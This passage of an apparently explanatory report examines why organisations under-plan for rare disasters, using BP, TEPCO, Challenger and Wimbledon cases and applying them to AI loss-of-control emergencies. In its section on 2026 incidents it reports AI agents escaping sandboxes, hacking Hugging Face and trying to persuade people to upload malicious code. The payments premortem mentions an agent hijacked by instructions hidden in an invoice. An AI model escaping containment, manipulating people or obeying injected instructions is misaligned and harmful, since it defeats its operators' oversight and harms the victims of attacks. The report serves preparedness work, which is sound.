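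The commission's chairmen wrote that this record had given the industry "a false sense of security", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. They also criticised the regulator, which collected revenue from drilling and so had a reason to promote it. BP therefore fits both explanations. It is also the closest of the three cases to crowding out, because BP had described an enormous loss in writing but still lacked the means to limit it. But "low-probability" is imprecise. If BP's managers thought the chance was one in a million a year, the equipment would have been worth only $20,000 a year to them, and their mistake would have been in the estimate.

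### What the spill response suggests about planning

BP gave its engineers more or less unlimited money, and they designed and built a new cap that stopped the flow after 87 days. Sceptics of planning could cite this as evidence that BP improvised well. The commission's staff called the effort "herculean", but thought it would have gone better with research and planning beforehand.

If BP could have fitted a ready-made cap in three weeks, about three-quarters of the spilled oil would have stayed in the well, according to a rough calculation that assumes a constant flow. In the break-even formula, *r*, the share of the loss a plan averts, would then be about 75% for the oil itself, far above the 1% in the AI official's base case. The real figure might be lower, because a cap designed for another well might not have fitted this one, and the engineers worried that closing the well would force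 oil out through the surrounding rock.

The government was no better prepared. The agency responsible for offshore drilling had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's work. When senior officials asked what the agency would do if the government took over from BP, two of its staff said it would hire a major oil company. A government that had to take control of an escaped AI system might have a similar problem if most of the people who understood the system worked for its developer.

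A small piece of advance planning did make a difference. BP closed the new cap on 15 July to test whether the well would hold. The pressure was lower than expected but not low enough to prove a leak, and by that evening the government's scientific advisers wanted to reopen the well. Admiral Cook of the Coast Guard reminded colleagues that BP and the government had already agreed to keep the well closed for 24 hours after such a reading and to consult before opening it. Overnight, a government scientist working from a phone photograph of the pressure data found an explanation that didn't involve a leak, and the well stayed shut. The rule took almost no effort to write, though keeping the well closed might have made the outcome much worse if oil really had been escaping into the rock.

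### TEPCO's unwelcome calculation

TEPCO had considered the possibility of a large tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant before one struck in 2011. Japan Press Weekly reports that in 2008 the company calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake offshore could send waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres towards its Fukushima plants, and that Daiichi was prepared for only 5.7 metres. TEPCO said it needed to check the calculation. It gave the results to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

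TEPCO had some grounds to doubt the calculation, which assumed that an earthquake like one that struck further north in 1896 could happen off Fukushima. A TEPCO official later described it as an extreme simulation. In a timeline published after the accident, the company also noted that its geologists had found no sediment from the Jogan tsunami of 869 in southern Fukushima prefecture.

Other evidence makes it harder to believe that TEPCO simply thought the risk was negligible. An internal document from 2008 described stronger defences as "inevitable", according to *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'*. The document emerged in a lawsuit against TEPCO, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that it contradicted the company's account. In October 2012 a TEPCO reform team acknowledged that staff had feared that stronger measures against severe accidents would alarm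 local people, help the company's opponents in court and lead to demands to close plants until the work was done.

Fear of how the public will react gives companies a reason not to look for risks. Even announcing that a plan was necessary could have hurt TEPCO, because the public would have learned that the existing plant wasn't safe enough. An AI company might similarly worry that publishing a plan for what to do if it lost control of its models would frighten customers or invite regulation.

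TEPCO's culture probably made the problem worse. International House of Japan (2026) quotes the parliamentary investigation, which described the company's governance as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility", and notes that many reports criticised employees' tendency to obey superiors without question. The company was unlikely to act on a calculation that would have required expensive building work unless a senior executive supported it.

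Delay would usually have been harmless. If a tsunami of this size came once in 1,000 years, the chance of one arriving in the 33 months between June 2008 and March 2011 was about 0.3%. But TEPCO could have bought some protection while it checked the science, such as waterproof rooms for electrical equipment and mobile generators on higher ground. If these measures cost $10 million a year and would have averted a tenth of a $200 billion loss, they would have been worth buying as long as the chance of such a tsunami was above 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years. A company could therefore have justified them even if it was unsure whether the tsunami calculation was right.

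Whether stronger defences would have worked is still in dispute. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay some of the evacuees who had sued it but cleared the government, reasoning that regulating the company would hardly have prevented the accident. The ruling gives some support to the view that preparation has limited value, but it was about preventing the accident, and the reactors also needed a better response once the power had failed.

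TEPCO's failure to plan was mainly due to incentives. Executives may have sincerely doubted the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, but they also had good reasons to put off accepting it.

### NASA's two estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors to estimate the chance that a flight would end in disaster. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

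The managers had little evidence for their figure. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Drawing on this study, Feynman wrote that mature rockets might fail only 1 time in 50, and that 1 in 100 might be possible with special care. NASA replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

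*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about 0.025%. The loss was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

NASA had also grown more accepting of O-ring damage with each flight that returned safely, when it should have grown more worried. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings by up to a third of their radius. Tests showed that a ring would fail only if cut three times as deeply, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all.

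Price notes that the shuttle had no system for rescuing its crew. By the managers' estimate of the risk, 1 in 100,000 per flight, that was a reasonable choice. If each life is valued at $7 million, the figure Shulman and Thornley used, a system certain to save all seven astronauts would have been worth about $490 a flight. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been worth $490,000, so the case for building one depended almost entirely on whose estimate NASA used.

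The *Challenger* managers used a number about a thousand times too low, rather than accepting a 1% risk and then ignoring it, so the case isn't an example of crowding out in the sense used here. Feynman suggested that NASA may have given the low figure to reassure the government and protect its funding, which would make it a product of incentives, like the convenient estimates discussed earlier. He also suggested that the managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, which would make it an ordinary, though very large, mistake.

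### Wimbledon's pandemic insurance

The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis championships, is the best-known example of an organisation that benefited from preparing for a rare disaster. It took out pandemic insurance after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and kept it until Covid-19 forced it to cancel the 2020 tournament. Press reports put the premium at about $2 million a year, or roughly $34 million over 17 years, and the payout at about $142 million.

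At those prices, the club would break even on average if the chance of a pandemic cancelling the tournament was about 1.4% a year. British officials put the chance of any pandemic at 3%, so the insurance was worth its price on average only if nearly half of all pandemics would stop the tournament, and the 2009 influenza pandemic did not. The price wasn't an obvious bargain, but the club was prudent to pay it, because a club that depends on two weeks of tennis for most of its income may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid losing a whole year of that income.

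The club's decision was easier than the AI official's for several reasons. The club would bear the loss itself, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to pay for someone else's protection. An insurer offered a definite price and a reasonably definite payout, so nobody had to estimate whether the plan would work. The club could also renew the policy each year without writing a new plan. It couldn't get the same cover for 2021, by which time everyone understood the risk.

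The policy replaced lost income but did nothing to keep the tournament going. A government could similarly arrange emergency funding for an AI failure and still not know how to stop the system causing it.

### How managers and insurers treat rare losses

Interviews with executives suggest that BP, TEPCO and NASA weren't unusual in paying little attention to probabilities. In 1987 the management scholars James March and Zur Shapira reviewed research on how managers think about risk, including interviews with American and Israeli executives. They concluded that managers are rather insensitive to probability estimates and pay more attention to whether a decision might cause them to miss an important target. Managers also distinguished taking risks from gambling, because they believed they could control the risks they took through skill and effort.

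This only partly fits the view that people ignore small probabilities. A manager who cares about targets may take an unlikely loss seriously if it threatens this year's results, but ignore a more likely one that would come after they retire. Managers' belief that they can control risks may be more relevant to AI. A company that expects its engineers to fix problems as they appear will see less need for a plan that assumes they can't. The research is also old, and managers' interview answers may not match how they spend their budgets.

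Insurers, who are expected to be good at assessing rare losses, have become more cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The year before, the insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion that applied to almost any use of AI in several types of policy. But other insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, have started selling cover for losses caused by faulty AI products.

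An insurer may exclude AI even if it thinks losses are unlikely. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, an insurer that covers all of them can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and will hardly ever have more than 20. If the businesses all rely on the same AI model, and either all of them have losses in a given year or none do, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion. It would need to hold far more capital, and might reasonably refuse to sell the policy.

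An exclusion is therefore only weak evidence that insurers think an AI disaster is likely, and it doesn't suggest that they think one is unlikely. It also removes the annual premium that might have reminded a manager of a 0.1% risk. But a finance director who reads the exclusion will learn that the company must pay for its own AI losses, which might prompt some planning.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

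Famous disasters are a misleading sample of decisions about risk. Nobody investigates when a company decides against a plan and nothing happens, even if the decision was reckless. The sample also leaves out the many companies that were right not to spend the money.

Imagine 1,000 companies that each face a 0.1% chance a year of a disaster and decide not to prepare. Over 20 years, about 20 of them will suffer one. Investigators will find that all 20 lacked a plan, and probably that someone in each company had warned about the danger. If a plan would have cost each company $1 million a year and saved $500 million in a disaster, the 1,000 companies would have spent $20 billion to save about $10 billion, so they were right not to prepare. If it would have saved $2 billion in a disaster, they would have saved about $40 billion for the same $20 billion, so they were wrong. The investigators' findings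 would be much the same in either case.

The Wimbledon example has the opposite problem. Journalists wrote about the tournament's insurance policy because it paid out. An organisation that bought similar cover for 17 years and then cancelled it in 2019 would have attracted no attention.

Hindsight also affects how people read old documents. A large company produces many alarming calculations, and after an accident people look for the one that came true. TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami stands out because the real wave was about 14 metres. Courts have disagreed about what it should have meant to the company's executives at the time. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but in 2025 a higher court reversed the decision, finding that they couldn't have been expected to foresee the tsunami.

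Comparing companies that faced the same danger, including those it did not harm, gives better evidence. Japan Atomic Power had raised the wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai plant, down the coast from Fukushima, after a new local estimate of tsunami heights. The 2011 tsunami flooded part of the site, but enough pumps kept working for the operators to cool the reactor. The comparison is imperfect because Tokai faced a smaller wave and needed a cheaper wall. Still, a company in the same industry, with similar reasons to avoid alarming the public, acted on an uncertain estimate.

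A congressional hearing in June 2010 revealed that other major oil companies had spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico almost identical to BP's, and that several of them also mentioned walruses. None of those companies had suffered a deepwater blowout like BP's. IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, which reproduces the commission's findings, notes that the industry had no proven way to contain such a blowout quickly. BP's lack of preparation was therefore normal for its industry. The similarity between the companies doesn't show whether each had decided that a blowout was too unlikely to prepare for, or was waiting for the others to buy the equipment.

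## What AI companies and governments have prepared

BP and NASA's managers considered a disaster improbable, but many people at AI companies say they expect one soon. If organisations fail to plan because their estimates are low, AI companies should have some of the best contingency plans for a severe AI failure, and governments whose leaders dismiss the danger should have some of the worst.

Testing whether low probability estimates reduce planning would require each organisation's own estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much would be lost, made before it decided what to prepare, and a copy of its plan. Companies and governments rarely publish any of these. Researchers who study AI emergency planning have mostly compared governments' preparations with what a crisis would require, which doesn't establish whether a low estimate caused the gap. Public statements are a poor substitute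 for estimates, because an executive who calls a disaster "inevitable" could mean that it will happen next year or only eventually.

Secrecy also makes the plans hard to judge. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House could also have an unpublished response plan. But secrecy can hide the lack of a plan, as it did when British risk assessments referred for years to a SARS plan that the government later could not produce.

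### What AI executives rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Such an attack would be far less severe than extinction and much closer to the kind of failure a government could plan for. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

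The executives' planning is mostly about politics. They expect that after a disaster the public will turn against their companies and Democrats in Congress will quickly try to restrict AI. Their main response is to educate members of Congress now, so that the companies can influence whatever laws follow.

Suppose an insider who expects a major event within a year puts its probability at 50%, and the event would cost $100 billion. A $20 million plan that averted 1% of the loss would save $500 million on average, or 25 times its cost. The plan would still break even if it averted only 0.04% of the loss. If people with estimates this high neglect response plans, it can't be because the probability seems too small to them.

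The incentive explanation fits better, because the planning Curi describes is mostly about political threats to the companies themselves. But the companies' engineers may have response plans that Curi's sources didn't discuss. The insiders who expect a disaster also may not decide what their companies spend on preparing for one.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" covering a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's position is sensible, since a company can rehearse for a disaster without thinking it likely. Whether anyone acts on the results matters more. British health officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016 and agreed on 12 actions, but never assigned them to anyone.

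### What company safety frameworks cover

Many leading AI companies publish a frontier safety policy, which commits them to particular precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare these policies with the four phases of China's emergency system:

- prevention and preparedness
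- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

The core of a frontier safety policy belongs to the first two phases. Before any emergency, the company decides how it will test its models, which results will trigger more protection, and what that protection will be. A company could follow such a policy fully and still not have decided who would take charge if a model escaped.

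Zhang and colleagues call this "emergency preparedness", but they say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, which makes their subject mostly prevention by this report's definitions. Readers could easily mistake a company's published safety policy for a plan to handle an emergency.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies didn't agree on which warning signs to look for. Detection relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Some companies may have improved their frameworks since then.

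An agreed reporting threshold matters because a company and a government would choose different ones. Suppose a false alarm would cost the government $1 million, while an early warning of a real emergency would avert $1 billion in losses. The government should then want to hear about any incident with more than a 0.1% chance of becoming an emergency. If raising the alarm would cost the company $10 million in lost business, and its own share of the averted loss is $100 million, it gains from reporting only when the chance exceeds 10%. Without an agreed rule, the company would not report incidents whose chance of becoming an emergency is between 0.1% and 10%.

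Agreeing on a threshold in advance takes little effort and can prevent an argument during an emergency. When BP closed the new cap on its leaking oil well in 2010, a rule agreed beforehand kept the well shut while scientists worked out what an ambiguous pressure reading meant. An AI company and a government could similarly agree on what the company must report, whom it must call, and who decides what happens next.

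Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers, too, have worked extensively on preventing AI systems from escaping human control but very little on what to do if one escapes. Gruetzemacher proposes a framework with one part for containing the system and ending the threat, and another for building institutions and infrastructure that would limit the harm.

### The AI agents that escaped in 2026

Companies and governments had a small rehearsal for an AI catastrophe in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected the attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails to test their hacking skills. It had put the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but they got out.

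Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported incidents of their own. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, described the cases to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape. In some cases, agents tried to persuade real people to do things the agents' operators had never intended, such as uploading malicious code.

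The response to the OpenAI incident had gaps that a plan might have filled. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Lieu wants to require a way of shutting down advanced AI systems, so he has a reason to emphasise the delay. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) points out that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models to analyse the attack, because the companies restrict access to them. The companies could have decided in advance who may grant emergency access to the victim of an attack. That would have taken almost no resources, and nobody would have needed a precise probability estimate to see its value.

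Experts disagree about what the incident means for the future. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it a shift "from theory to reality" in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) and expected more such failures. Lawfare quotes security specialists who blamed OpenAI's engineering instead. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Narayan partly agrees with both. He thinks existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents, but also notes that the organisations the agents affected had met their countries' cybersecurity standards.

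This disagreement matters more for prevention than for contingency planning. Someone writing a response plan needs to know how often agents are likely to escape, and both careless engineering and clever agents make escapes more likely.

The incidents can also be used to estimate the risk in a new way. If agents escape ten times a year and one escape in 10,000 leads to a national disaster, the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year. If one escape in 1,000 does, the chance is 1%, and if one in 100,000 does, it is 0.01%. The 2026 cases provide some evidence about how often agents escape but very little about how often an escape would become a disaster. All began in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they may not be a good guide to failures in ordinary use.

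It is hard to tell how much the incidents changed experts' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its expert panel in May and June, before the disclosures. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted afterwards that they had been too confident in companies' precautions, but gave no figure for the change.

### How Britain's plans changed

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the British government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI. Narayan replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He then described research into the problem, including projects worth up to £27 million on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. He didn't mention a response plan or say who would lead a response.

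Jarvis was also asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say, but replied that the government kept all its risks under review, that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the separate departmental register already covered loss of control. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The government's guide to it still describes AI as a chronic risk. The new acute risks in the guide include a "digital resilience failure" and disruption to data infrastructure, but none is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions.

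The guide mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier, and departments must now show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies. This should help them prepare for a criminal who uses AI to attack a power company. It is less helpful for an emergency in which a developer has lost control of its own AI system and there is no human attacker.

In September, after the incidents, Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on biological threats from AI and one to build a "UK Government agentic AI incident response capability". The money came from a wider defence investment plan, so the incidents may not have prompted it.

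The break-even formula gives a rough idea of the risk that would justify this spending. Suppose half the money pays for the response capability over five years, or £11.5 million a year, and the capability would avert 1% of a £1 trillion loss. It would be worth its cost if the chance of such a loss were above about 0.12% a year, so the government doesn't need an alarming forecast to justify the programme.

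*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that on 12 October the UK government said it was studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It also planned to look at how organisations could report near misses, which would give officials better data on how often agents escape. The next day, *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that the minister thought a breach was likely. The government was still working out how to respond to a breach involving AI agents.

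The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table, the minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI is improving "much faster than anyone expected". The committee could settle who is in charge during an AI emergency if it keeps meeting. The ministerial committee that discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 asked for more ambitious plans but never met again.

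Britain's preparations grew quickly in the second half of 2026, though the government hasn't published a probability estimate that would explain the change. A House of Lords Library briefing describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of AI as uncertain. The incidents may have raised officials' private estimates, or they may have forced ministers to discuss a risk that officials already accepted.

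### What the United States has instead of an AI plan

The US government has many parts of a response plan. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, told agencies to include AI in their existing instructions for handling cyber incidents and to set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) welcomed this but called the Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" with gaps. The CNAS report recommended contingency plans for specific AI scenarios and regular exercises with companies. The law firm Spencer Fane says that the Action Plan's security measures rely on voluntary cooperation and that an executive order in June 2026 added a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

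The United States also has a general plan for major cyber incidents, first published in 2016. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* describes a draft update from December 2024, which sets out how agencies would work together and ranks incidents on a six-level scale. The top level, "black", is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives. The plan would cover much of the disaster that AI executives expect, since a power company's customers need the same help whether people or an AI attacked it.

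The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI emergency preparedness, says there is no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It adds that "reporting is not response", because rules that require companies to report incidents don't specify what the government should do next. An earlier paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), examined the federal government's ability to detect and respond to three kinds of AI threat, including loss of control.

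A planner would also have to find out who has the legal authority to act. A president who declares a national emergency can use more than 130 legal powers, but Congress didn't design them for AI. CNAS describes several that might help, and each has limits.

| Power | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can restrict international transactions | The emergency must come wholly or largely from outside the United States |
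| Defense Production Act | The president can direct parts of American industry | Its main powers had expired by November 2025 |
| Emergency cybersecurity directives | The government can order its agencies to act within days or hours | They apply to civilian agencies and their contractors, not to private companies generally |
| Emergency rulemaking | An agency can skip the usual public consultation | The agency needs a good reason, and critics say agencies overuse the power |

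Presidents have used the first of these in 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976. It might not apply if an American company's model escaped from an American data centre. Government lawyers could work out which powers would apply for a tiny fraction of the plan's $20 million cost, and their answer would be useful whether the chance of an emergency was 0.01% or 1% a year.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration worked privately with companies on safety measures after the summer's incidents, and that lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc". Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Informal arrangements can be quick, but it should be clear before an emergency which office is in charge.

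The clearest new arrangement is between the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House. They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A channel would settle how one government warns the other, but each would still need its own rules for when to use it.

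### China's emergency plan

China has added AI to its national emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover response and recovery as well as prevention.

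The US has no obvious equivalent to these guidelines, but the guidelines may be of little help in a severe failure. Zhang and colleagues think China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and that its emergency preparations for AI remain underdeveloped. A company may know how to report a hacked chatbot but not how to handle a system that has copied itself onto computers in several countries.

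China has had a single framework for emergencies since the early 2000s, so officials could add AI to the emergencies it covers without creating a new system or first agreeing on how likely a disaster was. That makes it easier to start planning, but adding AI to the framework doesn't show that anyone has prepared for the worst cases.

### When a low extinction estimate hides other failures

An official might also neglect planning because they have the wrong event in mind. Forecasters think human extinction is very unlikely, but their estimate is a poor guide to the chance of a smaller failure, such as one that cuts off the electricity for a month. An official who recalls only the extinction estimate might conclude that no plan for AI emergencies is necessary.

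The word "catastrophe" makes this mistake easier because its definition varies. Zhang and colleagues use it for an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used it for the death of over a tenth of humanity. The panel put the chance of that by 2050 at 2%, and the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62%. An official who used the 2% figure for the smaller kind of event would underestimate its probability by a factor of about 30.

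Correcting the mistake doesn't always change the decision. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 exercise put existential catastrophe at 0.12% by 2100, or about 0.0016% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The $20 million plan in the base case breaks even if the chance of a $10 trillion failure is 0.02% a year, so a sceptic should buy it if such a failure is more than about 13 times as likely as an existential catastrophe. In Carlsmith's estimates, a trillion-dollar failure is only about three times as likely, and at that ratio the sceptic would still be right to refuse the plan.

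But many sceptics should expect a higher ratio than Carlsmith's. A sceptic can think extinction unlikely because people would notice a dangerous AI system and stop it in time. Suppose an official thinks that AI systems have a 1% chance each year of starting a severe failure, and that people would stop 99% of these failures from causing extinction. The official's extinction estimate is then 0.01% a year. If people would stop only 90%, the estimate rises to 0.1%. An official who reasons this way can't use the low estimate to justify having no response plan, because the estimate already assumes that the response will work.

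It is easy to treat a low probability of catastrophe as a reason not to plan, but the public statements of ministers and sceptics don't provide a clear case of this mistake. In answers to Parliament, Narayan never cites a low chance of extinction as a reason not to plan. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe but still recommend early warning systems. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), yet his government agreed to the incident channel with China. These examples show that people who dismiss the risk of extinction can still prepare for smaller failures.

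### How well the four views fit

The tendency to treat small probabilities as zero can't explain what AI companies do, because many of their staff expect a major event within a year. It might explain Britain's slow start. In early 2026, ministers acknowledged a risk of losing control but described only research, then announced several new measures within months of the incidents. Homeowners react similarly to a flood. But the incidents were also evidence that AI agents could escape and attack other organisations, so even a careful official would have had reason to raise their estimate.

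There are good reasons to doubt an expensive containment plan, but they are much weaker reasons not to decide who warns the public and which agency takes charge, since a government would need to do both even if nobody could switch the system off. Hugging Face detected the attack without a national plan for AI emergencies, and CNAS reports that the damage was repaired. If Narayan is right that standard security measures would have prevented the incidents, spending on prevention may have been the better choice. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The essay on Schneier on Security argues that compulsory shutdown switches and other controls are futile because powerful models are already available worldwide.

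Incentives best explain the companies' behaviour, though the evidence is mostly one news report about private exercises. They explain governments' behaviour less well. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would gain many votes or much money from a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but both stand to lose a great deal if they mistake a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, so they have a strong interest in preparing.

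China's emergency system and the US–China channel show that governments can begin planning without publishing a probability of catastrophe, and perhaps without even agreeing on one. So far, these efforts have mostly produced the inexpensive parts of a plan, such as categories of incident and a way to make contact. Governments that want to build expensive response capabilities will still have to decide how much those capabilities are worth.

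Britain's new programme could eventually provide better evidence. If its funding falls after a few years without a serious incident while officials' estimates stay the same, fading attention or weak incentives would explain the drop better than a low estimate would. Researchers could check this only if the government recorded its estimates now, before anyone knows whether another serious incident will happen.

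## Whether premortems and longer time frames lead people to prepare

Once people agree that a disaster is unlikely, they often stop discussing it without working out what to do if it happens. Two inexpensive techniques might keep the discussion going. In a **premortem**, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The other technique is to state the same risk over a longer period, so that a 1% chance each year becomes a 26% chance over 30 years.

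### How a premortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the usual steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
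5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and anyone who raises a remote possibility has to show that it is likely enough to matter. In a premortem, the team assumes the failure has already happened, so it can go straight to the causes. An official who puts the chance of a severe AI failure at 0.1% a year can take part in a premortem without changing that estimate.

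The exercise also makes criticism part of the job. Klein describes a project to give military planners new computer algorithms. In the premortem, a team member who had sat silently through a long opening meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

### A premortem for a payments system

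Suppose a bank is about to let an AI agent approve and send payments to its suppliers. The project leader tells the team that, six months after launch, the agent sent $40 million to criminals over a weekend and the bank took two days to stop it. The team's reasons include these:

- Someone had hidden instructions to the agent in an invoice.
- The weekend staff noticed the payments, but none of them had the authority to suspend the agent.
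- Suspending it blocked new payments but not the hundreds already in the queue.
- Nobody knew whom to call at the banks that received the money.

The bank could address the first reason through prevention, such as better screening of invoices. To address the others, it could plan its response by letting the duty manager suspend the agent without asking anyone, building a switch that also freezes the queue, and agreeing with other banks on how to recall stolen money at a weekend.

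If these measures cost $50,000 a year and would halve the loss, they are worth buying when the chance of such a theft is above 0.25% a year. The team still has to consider how likely a theft is, but by then it can weigh that likelihood against the price of a specific plan.

In Klein's premortem, team members imagine that their project has failed and explain why. They could answer by listing only things to prevent, so a team that wants a contingency plan should also ask why the failure took so long to stop.

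### What researchers have measured

Klein writes that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But Collins writes in *The premortem* that people in the experiment produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess how good those reasons were. A team might list 13 reasons instead of ten, but the extra three could all be useless.

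Several later experiments measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or did none of these. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then wrote down solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

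In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not lose confidence in the same way. In a second experiment, with 43 students, there was no clear difference in confidence between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group.

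Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident before. If a premortem lowered confidence in good and bad plans alike by 20 points, it wouldn't help people tell them apart. The students' confidence may have recovered because their solutions were good, or simply because they had written some.

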